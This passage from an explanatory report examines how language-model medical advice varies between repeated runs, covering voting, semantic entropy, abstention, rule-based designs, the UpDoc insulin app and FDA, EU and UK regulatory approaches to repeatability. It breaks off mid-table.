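The vote prevented less than one high-risk error per 200 questions. It added only 11% to the waiting time, because a server can process the runs in parallel, but most of the models had to generate 20 answers instead of one. The vote was compared with greedy decoding, which already avoids the model's rarer answers, so a comparison with a single sampled run might have favoured voting a little more.

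Voting changed so little because the runs rarely disagreed. Wind and colleagues scored agreement between runs from 0 to 100%, and the average was 96.7%. On 6.9% of questions, a model made a high-risk error with an agreement score of at least 80%. These errors made up about three-quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after the vote.

Wind and colleagues also had groups of three different models vote, and on average these groups did slightly worse than their best member. One group combined Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1, each from a different company. It answered 14.5% of the questions incorrectly, and on 7.0% all three models chose the same wrong option. Each of the 15 most dangerous questions led at least 18 of the study's 34 models to make a high-risk error, and one question led 33 of them to make one.

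Better information helped much more. When the models also received a short explanation written by a clinician, average accuracy across the 34 models rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote them, so the result is an upper limit. When software retrieved passages from a radiology reference site instead, accuracy rose only to 76.0% and high-risk errors fell only to 9.6%.

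### Taking the most urgent answer

A majority vote treats all errors alike, but in triage a missed emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary visit. An alternative is to run the model five times and follow the most urgent answer. Suppose each run independently recognises an emergency 70% of the time. The chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, so the rule catches 99.8% of emergencies. But if each run also raises a false alarm for 5% of patients without an emergency, the rule raises one for 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵).

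Rules between these two are possible. The table applies four of them to 1,000 imaginary patients, 20 of whom have an emergency:

| Send to emergency care if | Emergencies caught | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single run recommends it | 70% | 14 | 49 |
| at least three of five runs do | 84% | 17 | 1 |
| at least two of five runs do | 97% | 19 | 22 |
| any of five runs does | 99.8% | 20 | 222 |

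With these numbers, requiring two runs out of five looks like the best compromise, since it catches more emergencies than a single run and raises fewer false alarms. Following the most urgent answer catches about one more emergency but raises 200 more false alarms. That might be acceptable if a false alarm means a call from a nurse, but probably not if it means an ambulance.

The most-urgent rule also makes advice less repeatable for most patients. For someone without an emergency, two single runs disagree about emergency care 9.5% of the time. Two results from the rule disagree 35% of the time, because each has a 23% chance of a false alarm. The rule may be safer overall, but it would score worse than a single run on a test that measured only repeatability.

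The rule works only if the model recognises each emergency at least sometimes. If it always recognises 70% of emergencies and never the other 30%, all four rules catch 70%. In Harada's audit, GPT-4o mini failed so consistently at temperature 1 that, even with the better of the two prompts, the most urgent of five answers to a warning sign would have reached the acceptable minimum at most 1.5% of the time.

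### Disagreement as a warning sign

Software can use disagreement between runs to identify doubtful answers instead of to choose a winner. The best-known method is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model was asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right mutant form of a protein and sometimes a different one.

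The method samples about ten answers and groups those that entail each other. In its simplest version, which needs only the text, it then calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g), summed over the groups g

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. If all ten replies about the sore calf recommend a doctor's visit in equivalent terms, the entropy is 0. If one recommends rest, it is 0.47, and if five do, it is 1. The software can then warn the reader or withhold the answer when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

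Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, measuring how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5. Entropy based on the exact wording scored 0.69, because it also rose when answers differed only in phrasing. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it separated answers that gave a full date from an answer that gave only the year, and wrongly flagged them as doubtful.

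Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) applied semantic entropy to GPT-4o's answers to specialist exam questions in obstetrics and gynaecology, with ten runs per question. Semantic entropy scored 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities. On a sample of answers judged by clinical experts, it scored 0.97, but this result is hard to rely on because the grouping by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases.

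The method can also require a lot of computation. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* generated 15 answers to each question about a medical image, then had the same model compare every pair of answers. That is 105 pairs per question, seven times the number of answers.

A single run may be enough for multiple-choice questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability GPT-4o gave to its chosen option scored 0.87 at separating right answers from wrong ones on medical exams. This works because one token contains the whole answer. In a written reply, the important token is hard to find. The software also needs access to the probabilities.

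### Withholding doubtful answers

A system *abstains* when it withholds an answer because it is uncertain. Suppose a triage assistant replies only when all five runs agree, and otherwise passes the patient to a nurse. For a case where 90% of runs are right, all five agree about 59% of the time, and their shared answer is almost always right. The other 41% of the time, the patient goes to the nurse. Someone who sends the same message twice may therefore get advice the first time and be passed to a nurse the second, but this variation does little harm if a nurse is available.

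Abstention does not stop errors that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, withholding every answer with an agreement score below 80% would still have let through about three-quarters of the high-risk errors. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found a similar problem on clinical questions designed to require flexible thinking. The runs of leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed far more often than their low accuracy justified, and smaller models were even more overconfident.

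Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether a model can keep its error rate within a target by withholding answers when entropy is high. They used questions with known answers to find the highest entropy at which the model could answer and still meet the target, then applied this limit to new questions. On biomedical questions, one small model, Ministral 8B, could not get its error rate below 15% unless it withheld nearly all its answers. When the target was strict, the actual error rate was well above it.

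Many wrong answers had an entropy of almost zero, so no limit could separate them from correct ones. Phillips and colleagues therefore added a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether its answer will be correct. Combining the two generally worked better than using entropy alone, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. To build such a probe, a hospital would need access to the model's internal state and a set of questions with known answers to train the probe on. All four models in the study were small, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

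The simplest way to allow abstention is to let the model choose "I don't know". *CLEAR* (2026) tested this on medical questions and found that only 4 of 17 models used the option sensibly. Models abstained most often when the option was worded as a rejection of all the listed answers, less often when it was an admission of uncertainty, and least often when it was a request for help from others. A triage assistant most needs the request for help, because a doubtful case should go to a person.

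### Combining notes fact by fact

Voting works only when different runs can give the same answer. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that self-consistency assumes a fixed set of possible answers. A clinical note has no such set. In Buskila's test, most of the short answers to health questions were unique, so a vote on the exact text would often have been split among ten answers with one vote each.

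Researchers have tried choosing the most typical text instead. In universal self-consistency, the model is given all its answers and selects the one most consistent with the rest. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) selects a typical answer by comparing numerical representations of the texts. These methods may avoid an unusually bad note, but the chosen note still comes from one run. If the flight appears in only two of five notes about the sore calf, the most typical note will probably leave it out.

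A better approach is to extract the facts from each note and combine those. The checklists for knee-replacement patients in the study by Ma and colleagues show what different rules would achieve. Besides the 126 of 180 necessary points that appeared in all three runs, the published totals imply that 27 appeared in two runs and 18 in one:

| Rule | Necessary points covered |
|---|---|
| One run | about 150 (83%) |
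| Keep points that appear in at least two of three runs | 153 (85%) |
| Keep points that appear in any run | 171 (95%) |

A majority vote would have recovered almost none of the omitted points, because it discards points that the model mentions in only one run. Keeping every point would have recovered most of them, but also kept every mistake, including potentially harmful statements that appeared in only some runs.

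A hospital could keep every fact from every run and then check each against the transcript. Combining the runs first would leave fewer missing facts and more extra ones, and the AI checkers tested by Fox and colleagues were much better at judging extra facts than missing ones. This suggestion is based on separate studies and would need testing on real notes. The software would have to recognise that "swollen calf" and "calf oedema" are the same fact, and a clinician would have to resolve contradictions, such as an allergy that appears in one note and not in another. Facts that no run mentioned would still be missing.

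Farquhar and colleagues describe a way to check individual facts in a long text without a transcript. They split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three times. If the new answers disagreed with each other or with the claim, the claim was probably invented. This might expose an invented allergy in a note, but only if the model doesn't invent the same allergy each time.

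### Fixed formats and rules

A fixed format limits the answers a model can give. If a triage assistant must return "today", "this week" or "home", the format removes differences in wording and lets software easily count and compare answers, but repeated runs can still choose different levels. In experiments by Dhage, which Mandl and colleagues cite, agents performed regulated tasks, and checking the format of their output had mixed effects on how often repeated runs matched. In most set-ups, the remaining variation disappeared only when the software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed structure before the agent used any tools.

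Developers can go further and use the model only to extract facts from the message, then have an ordinary program choose the advice by applying a rule to those facts. For the passenger with the sore calf, an invented rule might be that anyone with pain or swelling in one calf within four weeks of a long journey should see a doctor today. Given the same facts, the program always returns the same advice, and doctors can read the rule and correct it.

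The extracted facts can still vary. The model might count "a bit swollen" as swelling on one run and not on another. If a rule needs three facts and the model extracts each correctly on 98% of runs, independently of the others, all three are correct on about 94% of runs. The rule also needs a safe response to missing information. If the message doesn't mention travel, the program should ask about it rather than record that there was none.

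*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Oracle Health that combines voting with rules to assign billing codes to doctors' visits in the United States. GPT-4o reads the note and rates the complexity of the patient's problems, the complexity of the data the doctor reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. The system repeats this three times and takes a vote on each rating. A decision tree then calculates the code, using the official rule that a visit qualifies for a level if at least two of the three ratings reach it.

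With such a rule, a change in one rating may or may not change the result. If the ratings are moderate, moderate and low, the result is moderate, and it stays moderate if the low rating changes to high on another run. But if one of the moderate ratings falls to low, the result falls too. To find out how much the decision varies, a tester has to rerun the whole system, not just the extraction step.

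Voting across three runs produced 1.2% more correct codes than a single run but tripled the cost. Voting across five runs produced 3.1% more, at more than four times the cost. On the 99 visits in the test, these gains amount to at most about one and three extra correct codes, respectively. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the runs differed only through the unintended variation that remained. On a server with batch-invariant software, all the runs would have been identical and voting would have had no effect.

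The way a system breaks ties can also affect safety. Nassar and colleagues sort tied ratings and take the first, so if three runs return levels 1, 2 and 3, the system chooses 1. This would be cautious on a triage scale where 1 is the most urgent level, but on a scale that runs the other way, the system would choose the least urgent of the three ratings whenever all three runs disagreed.

### Checking a result before it takes effect

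Mandl and colleagues propose a general design for using models whose output varies in processes that need controlled results. The model can vary freely while it works, but its output takes effect only if it passes an *exit check*. Developers decide before the run which properties to check and what conditions they must meet, and the model can't change those conditions.

In their example, an AI agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment system. One run passes all seven conditions. Another uses an unapproved software library, so the exit check rejects it. A third writes different code that behaves the same way and also passes. But the conditions don't cover account numbers with lower-case letters, so two accepted versions could still handle these differently.

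For the triage assistant, an exit check could reject any reply that recommends rest when the extracted facts include a warning sign from a fixed list. The system could then send the patient to a nurse. This would remove only the differences between runs that the designers anticipated. If the list doesn't cover a swollen calf after a flight, for example, both "see a doctor today" and "rest for a week" would pass.

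Mandl and colleagues recommend this approach mainly for results that are easier to check than to produce, such as code that must pass a set of tests. For results that are hard to check and have irreversible effects, they recommend human approval or no language model at all. Medical advice often belongs in that group, since checking it may require the same judgement as giving it, and nobody can take it back once the patient has acted. Their paper is conceptual, and they have not tested whether the design makes real processes more stable.

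### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed protocol

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed algorithm to calculate the dose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company describes the app as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models.

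According to an FDA product summary (2025), a clinician first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose, and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing, chat or voice. The software calculates the next dose only from the clinician's protocol. By default, a single adjustment can't raise or lower the dose by more than 20%, although the clinician can change this limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and directs the patient to seek medical attention.

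This design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the conversation can still change the numbers that go into the calculation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, identifies the main remaining risk as extracting the wrong facts or sending them to the wrong place. Suppose a patient says their glucose is 115, within a target range of 80 to 130, and the app records 150. The algorithm could then raise a dose that should have stayed the same. On a dose of 20 units, the default limit would cap the increase at four units. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many such errors, and a connected glucose meter would avoid them.

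Symptoms are harder to confirm. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit wobbly this morning", one run might record a symptom of low blood sugar and another might treat it as small talk. The first could lead to a lower dose or a lock, and the second could allow an increase. The public documents don't report how often the app extracts the same facts from the same conversation. The product summary lists tests of the software, its security and its ease of use, but no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic under the planned updates and data imported from other sources to match manual entries exactly. Neither requirement covers how consistently the model interprets speech.

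Innolitics bases its account of how the parts fit together on patents and public statements, and the FDA's records do not include the model's name or settings. According to the analysis, the company's June 2026 announcement might refer to a newer version than the one in these records.

### Clinician review

A clinician who approves each result can stop a bad one before it reaches the patient if the mistake is visible. A doctor will probably notice a dose ten times too high, but can much more easily overlook a missing fact, such as the flight. Review therefore works better when the reviewer has information that didn't come from the model, such as the transcript.

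Showing doctors the disagreement between runs could also help. If the screen shows that seven of ten runs recommended a visit today and three recommended rest, the doctor knows that the case needs thought, which a single confident reply would hide. But ten matching replies could make the doctor too trusting, as in Hariprasad's example of the assistant that kept suggesting a clot in the lungs.

Nassar and colleagues warn that their system's good results may lead people to rely on it too much, a problem known as automation bias. They recommend that the software show its reasons and make them easy to check, but they did not test whether reviewers catch its errors.

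Reviewers also vary. When Nassar and colleagues' own expert rechecked 117 visits that a professional coder had coded, the two disagreed on 65. Mandl and colleagues point out that approval by people or by a second model adds another variable decision to the process. A hospital that relies on review should therefore give some of the same drafts to several clinicians, without telling them what the others decided, and measure how often they approve the same ones.

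## What medical device regulators ask for

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical software only if it counts as a medical device, and many uses of language models don't. For those that do, the agency has recommended that manufacturers measure how much the output varies between runs, but it has not set a limit on the variation.

### Which products are medical devices

Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends partly on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges that intention from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The law excludes some software, including tools that only give administrative support to a health facility. In its 2024 paper for an advisory committee, the agency listed help with clinical documentation as an administrative function. An ambient scribe may therefore reach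 hospitals without FDA review, even though an invented allergy in a note can change a patient's treatment.

The same model can run both regulated and unregulated products. A company that sells a triage assistant to advise patients about their own symptoms is most likely selling a device, because the FDA focuses on software that gives patient-specific diagnoses or treatment recommendations. General chatbots are currently outside the agency's remit, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. The passenger with the sore calf could get the same three replies from either product, but only the maker of the triage assistant would have to show the FDA how it tested its product. The FDA may also choose not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices, such as apps that generate reminders for people with chronic diseases.

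Because output varies between runs, the same product can fall on either side of these boundaries. The FDA gives the example of a product that summarises a patient's conversation with a doctor. If the model hallucinates, the summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody raised. If that happens on one run in 100, the product works as a diagnostic tool on that run and as a documentation tool on the other 99. A company that wants to stay outside the device rules therefore has its own reason to test the product on the same consultation many times.

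Many companies want to keep their products outside FDA device regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" with functions such as administrative work. The device rules don't require the makers of such tools to test repeatability, so a hospital that wants repeatability figures has to ask the maker for them or run the test itself.

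### What the FDA said in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 paper lists details that a manufacturer might have to give the FDA about a generative device, including the temperature, top-k, top-p and built-in prompts. The agency wrote that design information could help show "acceptable variability in device performance", but it did not say how much variability it would accept. Settings are a weak substitute for test results, since D'Amario and colleagues found that models at the same temperature differed widely in how often they kept the same answer. A company that uses a hosted model with a fixed temperature can't choose that setting, but it can still run each case many times and report the results.

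In the same paper, the FDA noted that it had never authorised an "unlocked" AI device, meaning one whose model keeps learning after release. A locked model can still give different answers to the same input if it samples its output at random.

The advisory committee went further than the paper. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), it recommended that the evidence submitted before a device goes on sale should characterise repeatability, reproducibility, rates of error and hallucination, and the severity of errors. Members accepted that this could be difficult for a company that builds on someone else's model. They also thought it might be important to tell users that outputs may not be reproducible. That warning would be more useful with a number. If clinicians read, for example, that urgency changed in 6% of repeated pairs, they could use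 that figure to decide whether to ask again.

The committee also supported combining the outputs of several models to make a device more robust. The evidence for this is mixed. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, groups of three models did slightly worse on average than their best member.

A year later, the committee met again to discuss a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists hallucinations, data drift and model bias among the risks, but does not mention repeatability. The omission is surprising because patients would use the chatbot alone at home, and it might recognise a remark as a sign of suicidal thoughts in one run but miss it in another.

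The January 2025 draft guidance, which is still not final, is more specific about repeatability. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA describes repeatability "and/or" reproducibility studies as a way to quantify the uncertainty in a device's output, and groups them with measures such as sensitivity and specificity. If the final version keeps "and/or", a manufacturer could test several prompts once each and never repeat a run. The draft also covers AI devices of every kind, many of which always give the same output for the same input, so a test that suits them may reveal little about a chatbot.

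Even the final version of the FDA's draft guidance would contain recommendations, not binding rules. The American College of Radiology objected that the draft encourages but doesn't require monitoring after a device goes on sale, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA states on its page for the paper that it "does not represent draft or final guidance" and that the agency is not communicating even proposed expectations about the evidence manufacturers should submit. Nothing in the paper can therefore serve as a limit on variability that companies must meet.

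Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites the precedent of AI devices in general. The FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, companies looked at the devices the agency cleared to learn what it would accept.

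The FDA's 2026 paper starts with the problem that testers can't try every input to a generative device. The agency writes that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate, in a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). It suggests treating a device somewhat like a doctor in training, who passes exams, works under supervision and is assessed again later.

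### The risk grid

How much evidence a device needs would depend on both what its software does and how serious the consequences are, from limited to severe, if someone relies on an incorrect output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four categories of software function: informational and non-directive, informational and action-directing, action-taking under a health professional's supervision, and action-taking with full autonomy. For example, a score for the risk of a future heart attack is non-directive, while a strong recommendation to seek emergency care is action-directing.

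Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes more of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a lot, although both only provide information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower in risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer doesn't make it less directive. A function that patients use directly may rank higher, because patients usually can't check the answer.

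The triage assistant for the sore calf would be action-directing, with severe consequences if it missed a clot. But its position could change from run to run, since one reply might explain that calf pain has several possible causes and another might tell the passenger to rest for a week. The FDA would judge long conversations by the course they can realistically take, because a chat that begins with general information may end up directing the patient. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer should place a function by the most directive answers it gives on repeated runs, even if most of its answers are only informative.

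Neither axis of the grid measures variability. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for managing medical device risks, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On that view, variability matters only if it changes the probability of harm. The two imaginary models that each give 10% wrong answers would then occupy the same square, even though one is wrong about the same patients every time and the other is wrong about patients at random.

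The grid has also drawn criticism for being vague. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how much scrutiny each region would bring, or how the regions correspond to the three existing classes of medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise two manufacturers could place similar devices in different regions. It also worries that if boundaries are sharp, a small change in how a company describes its device could greatly reduce the required testing, and companies would design around the boundary instead of the risk.

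### Repeated runs in the proposed benchmark

Before a device went on sale, it would first go through tests without patients, which the FDA calls benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a manufacturer would use the ones relevant to its device. One element, "robustness, reliability, reproducibility", covers tests with repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered input, and long conversations.

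In the sore calf example, a tester would send the same message many times, then reword it, then mention the flight last instead of first, and then check whether the assistant still took the flight into account after 20 more messages. Only the first test measures repeatability, so the tester would need to score each one separately. For example, a model that always picked the first treatment in a list would pick the same one on every repeated run, so the tester would need to reorder the list to detect the problem.

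A separate element covers whether the device recognises emergencies and sends patients to the right level of care, and counts both too much and too little urgency as failures. This matters because a test of repeated runs alone would have favoured models like GPT-4o mini, whose advice at temperature zero in Harada's audit was consistent but unsafe. A third element treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure.

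The FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the language model inside it. If a triage assistant takes a vote across five runs of its model, one test run would therefore include all five runs and the vote. The FDA would also credit a manufacturer for using fixed rules to keep the advice constant when the model's wording varies.

Innolitics sees signs that the FDA is considering common benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare devices across companies. To compare how much devices' answers vary between runs, a benchmark would have to fix the cases, the number of runs per case, and what counts as a different answer.

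The next step would be what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. It could involve tests on stored data from real patients, "shadow" use in which nobody acts on the output, conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and studies that follow new patients. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that not every device would need a study of new patients. Stored data suits repeated runs best, because a tester can submit the same real message 100 times. Shadow use normally produces one answer per patient, so it would show variability only if the manufacturer saved the inputs and ran them again.

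### Comparing a device with clinicians

Many medical questions have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing a device with either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". In the paper, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, the relevant question might be whether the device does at least as well as the reference clinician on the same task. The agency leaves open whether that clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. The comparison might also be with a clinician who uses the device, if the manufacturer intends it to be used that way.

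Whether a device passes can depend on which of the two comparators is used. Suppose each clinician on a panel of three chooses correctly between two treatments in 80% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. The median clinician is right 80% of the time, but the panel's majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A device that is right in 85% of cases would do better than the median clinician but worse than the majority vote.

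Judging a device against a panel also requires the panel to reach a consensus. In the sarcoma study by Li and colleagues, only 2 of 21 specialist centres supported the most popular plan for one patient. A device's agreement with that plan would show very little about the quality of its advice.

Neither comparison measures repeatability unless the manufacturer adds a test for it. Both imaginary models with 90% accuracy would beat a median clinician who scored 88%, even though one gives different answers in 18% of pairs of runs. A fair test would have the same clinicians judge the same cases again some weeks later, after they had forgotten their first answers, and compare how often their decisions and the device's changed. Disagreement between panel members could not replace this test.

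### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The 2026 paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards. Innolitics lists three possible forms of monitoring: repeating the original benchmark at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this work.

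Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the model on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The consultancy sells this kind of testing to manufacturers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument has some merit for rare answers. If a model wrongly tells patients like the passenger to rest on one run in 100, ten runs before launch have only a 10% chance of revealing it. A review of 300 real replies to such patients has a 95% chance, but by then the patients have already read them.

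Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on other devices but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to accept it. Lenz also points out a gap in the existing quality rules. A design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device may get worse without one. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be, and that vendors don't always make sure their products keep working well.

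Run-to-run variability makes monitoring harder. Suppose a manufacturer repeats a 50-case benchmark every night to catch changes to a hosted model. A model that always fails the same five cases scores 45 every night, so a fall to 42 means something has changed. A model that is right 90% of the time on every case also averages 45, but it scores 42 or lower about one night in eight even when nothing has changed. If the alarm is set at 42, the manufacturer will soon start ignoring it. Running each case several times a night would make the average steadier, and comparing the answers case by case would give more information than the total.

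The FDA also asks how a manufacturer could detect and respond to updates by the developer of the underlying model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The paper raises the possibility of a voluntary file in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, including any commitment to announce updates. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

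### Who would set the limit

Manufacturers would propose their own acceptance criteria. Hall Render reports that they would specify these in advance, along with the scope of testing, the scoring rules and the expert judges. Innolitics, Covington and Lenz mention no numerical limit on variation in their accounts of the paper. Innolitics refers to acceptance rates above 95%, but that figure comes from its own 2024 proposal for checking an AI grader.

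In device development, acceptance criteria come from design inputs, written statements of what the device has to do. A design input for an infusion pump might be a flow rate, and the pass mark follows from how much error a patient can tolerate. The FDA's paper acknowledges that generative devices produce varied outputs, but it doesn't discuss how to write design inputs for them. Lenz considers this the paper's main weakness and argues that the question should come before any discussion of risk grids and test methods.

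The criticism is fair. A design input for the triage assistant might require that, on at least a given share of runs, it tells patients with a newly swollen calf after a long flight to see a doctor the same day. The benchmark could then test whether the assistant reaches that share, but it wouldn't help the manufacturer decide whether to require 95% or 99.9%. If every company chose its own figure, two triage assistants could both pass with very different risks to patients.

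The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from an association of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with competing recommendations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to testing a device's general "competency". It wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs more urgent care, that identify where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't. This approach would suit repeated-run testing well, because a single figure for a whole device can hide a few tasks on which the decision changes from run to run.

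In an earlier letter to the FDA, the technology trade group CTA raised the opposite worry, that regulators might demand too much sameness. It warned that rules built for physical devices could force generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" and hold back improvements and rapid safety updates. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that every reply must be identical, but it does not apply to a limit on changed decisions. An assistant can respond to each patient's circumstances and receive frequent updates without giving opposite advice on the same day to two patients who send the same message.

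### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

Published accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, said the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but not yet one enabled by generative AI. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, the insulin app with a conversational language model, on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The app went through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a low- or moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

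The FDA's records confirm that it cleared the app. The conflict most likely comes from how the agency defines a generative device. In its 2024 paper, the FDA reserved the term for devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Because a fixed algorithm calculates UpDoc's doses, the agency may regard the app as a conventional dosing device with a conversational front end. The spokesperson did not explain the statement, so it could also be an error.

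UpDoc sets no precedent for how much a model's medical decisions may vary. A device whose model chose the dose would probably face a harder review. The FDA wrote in 2024 that adding generative AI to an existing kind of device could well raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and such questions can rule out the 510(k) route.

Some products are closer to patients than the list of authorised devices suggests. MedTech Dive describes a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which companies can collect real-world data without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. The FDA has also given several generative tools, including two that draft chest X-ray reports, "breakthrough" status, which does not permit their sale.

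### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to design software "to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". This requirement is binding, unlike the FDA's draft, but the regulation doesn't define repeatability or set a numerical standard for it. A manufacturer could argue that a chatbot whose wording varies still meets the requirement if its advice stays the same, since its intended use is to advise patients rather than to produce a particular text.

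The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This wording fits drift better than run-to-run variability. A model that is right 90% of the time on every case has the same accuracy each month, so it arguably performs consistently even though its answer for the same patient can change from run to run. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and "inconsistencies", which could cover conflicting answers, but the Act doesn't explicitly include them.

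Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 August 2028. The repeatability requirement in the device regulation does not depend on either date.

The essential requirements in the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 come from an older EU directive, which also requires repeatability from devices with programmable systems. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has since started AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers on how to test AI devices. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Under the directive's wording, the manufacturer of a triage assistant sold in Britain must still decide for itself how often the advice may change, as it must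 in the United States.

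## How much variation to allow

Neither the FDA nor European law sets a numerical limit on how often a triage assistant's advice may change, so the company that makes it has to set its own. It could draw on measurements of how often triage nurses change their minds about the same patient, the error limits US law sets for clinical laboratories, and the convention factories use for how much a measuring instrument may vary.

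### Nurses who rate the same patient twice

The closest human equivalent of two runs is one nurse rating the same patient twice. In *How reliable is emergency department triage?*, Fernandes, Wuerz and colleagues (1999) had emergency nurses rate five scripted patients, then rate them again within six weeks. Only 4 of the 12 nurses who completed both rounds gave all five patients the same urgency level both times. If every rating had the same chance of changing, that chance would be about one in five (0.8⁵ ≈ 4/12).

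Two later studies used written cases. Fernandes, McLeod and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale*, waited 90 days before the second round. de Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, tested nurses across Brazil. All three studies used kappa or a similar coefficient and got similar results:

| Study | Nurses who rated twice | Cases | Agreement with own earlier rating |
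|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes, Wuerz and colleagues | 12 | 5 | 0.76 |
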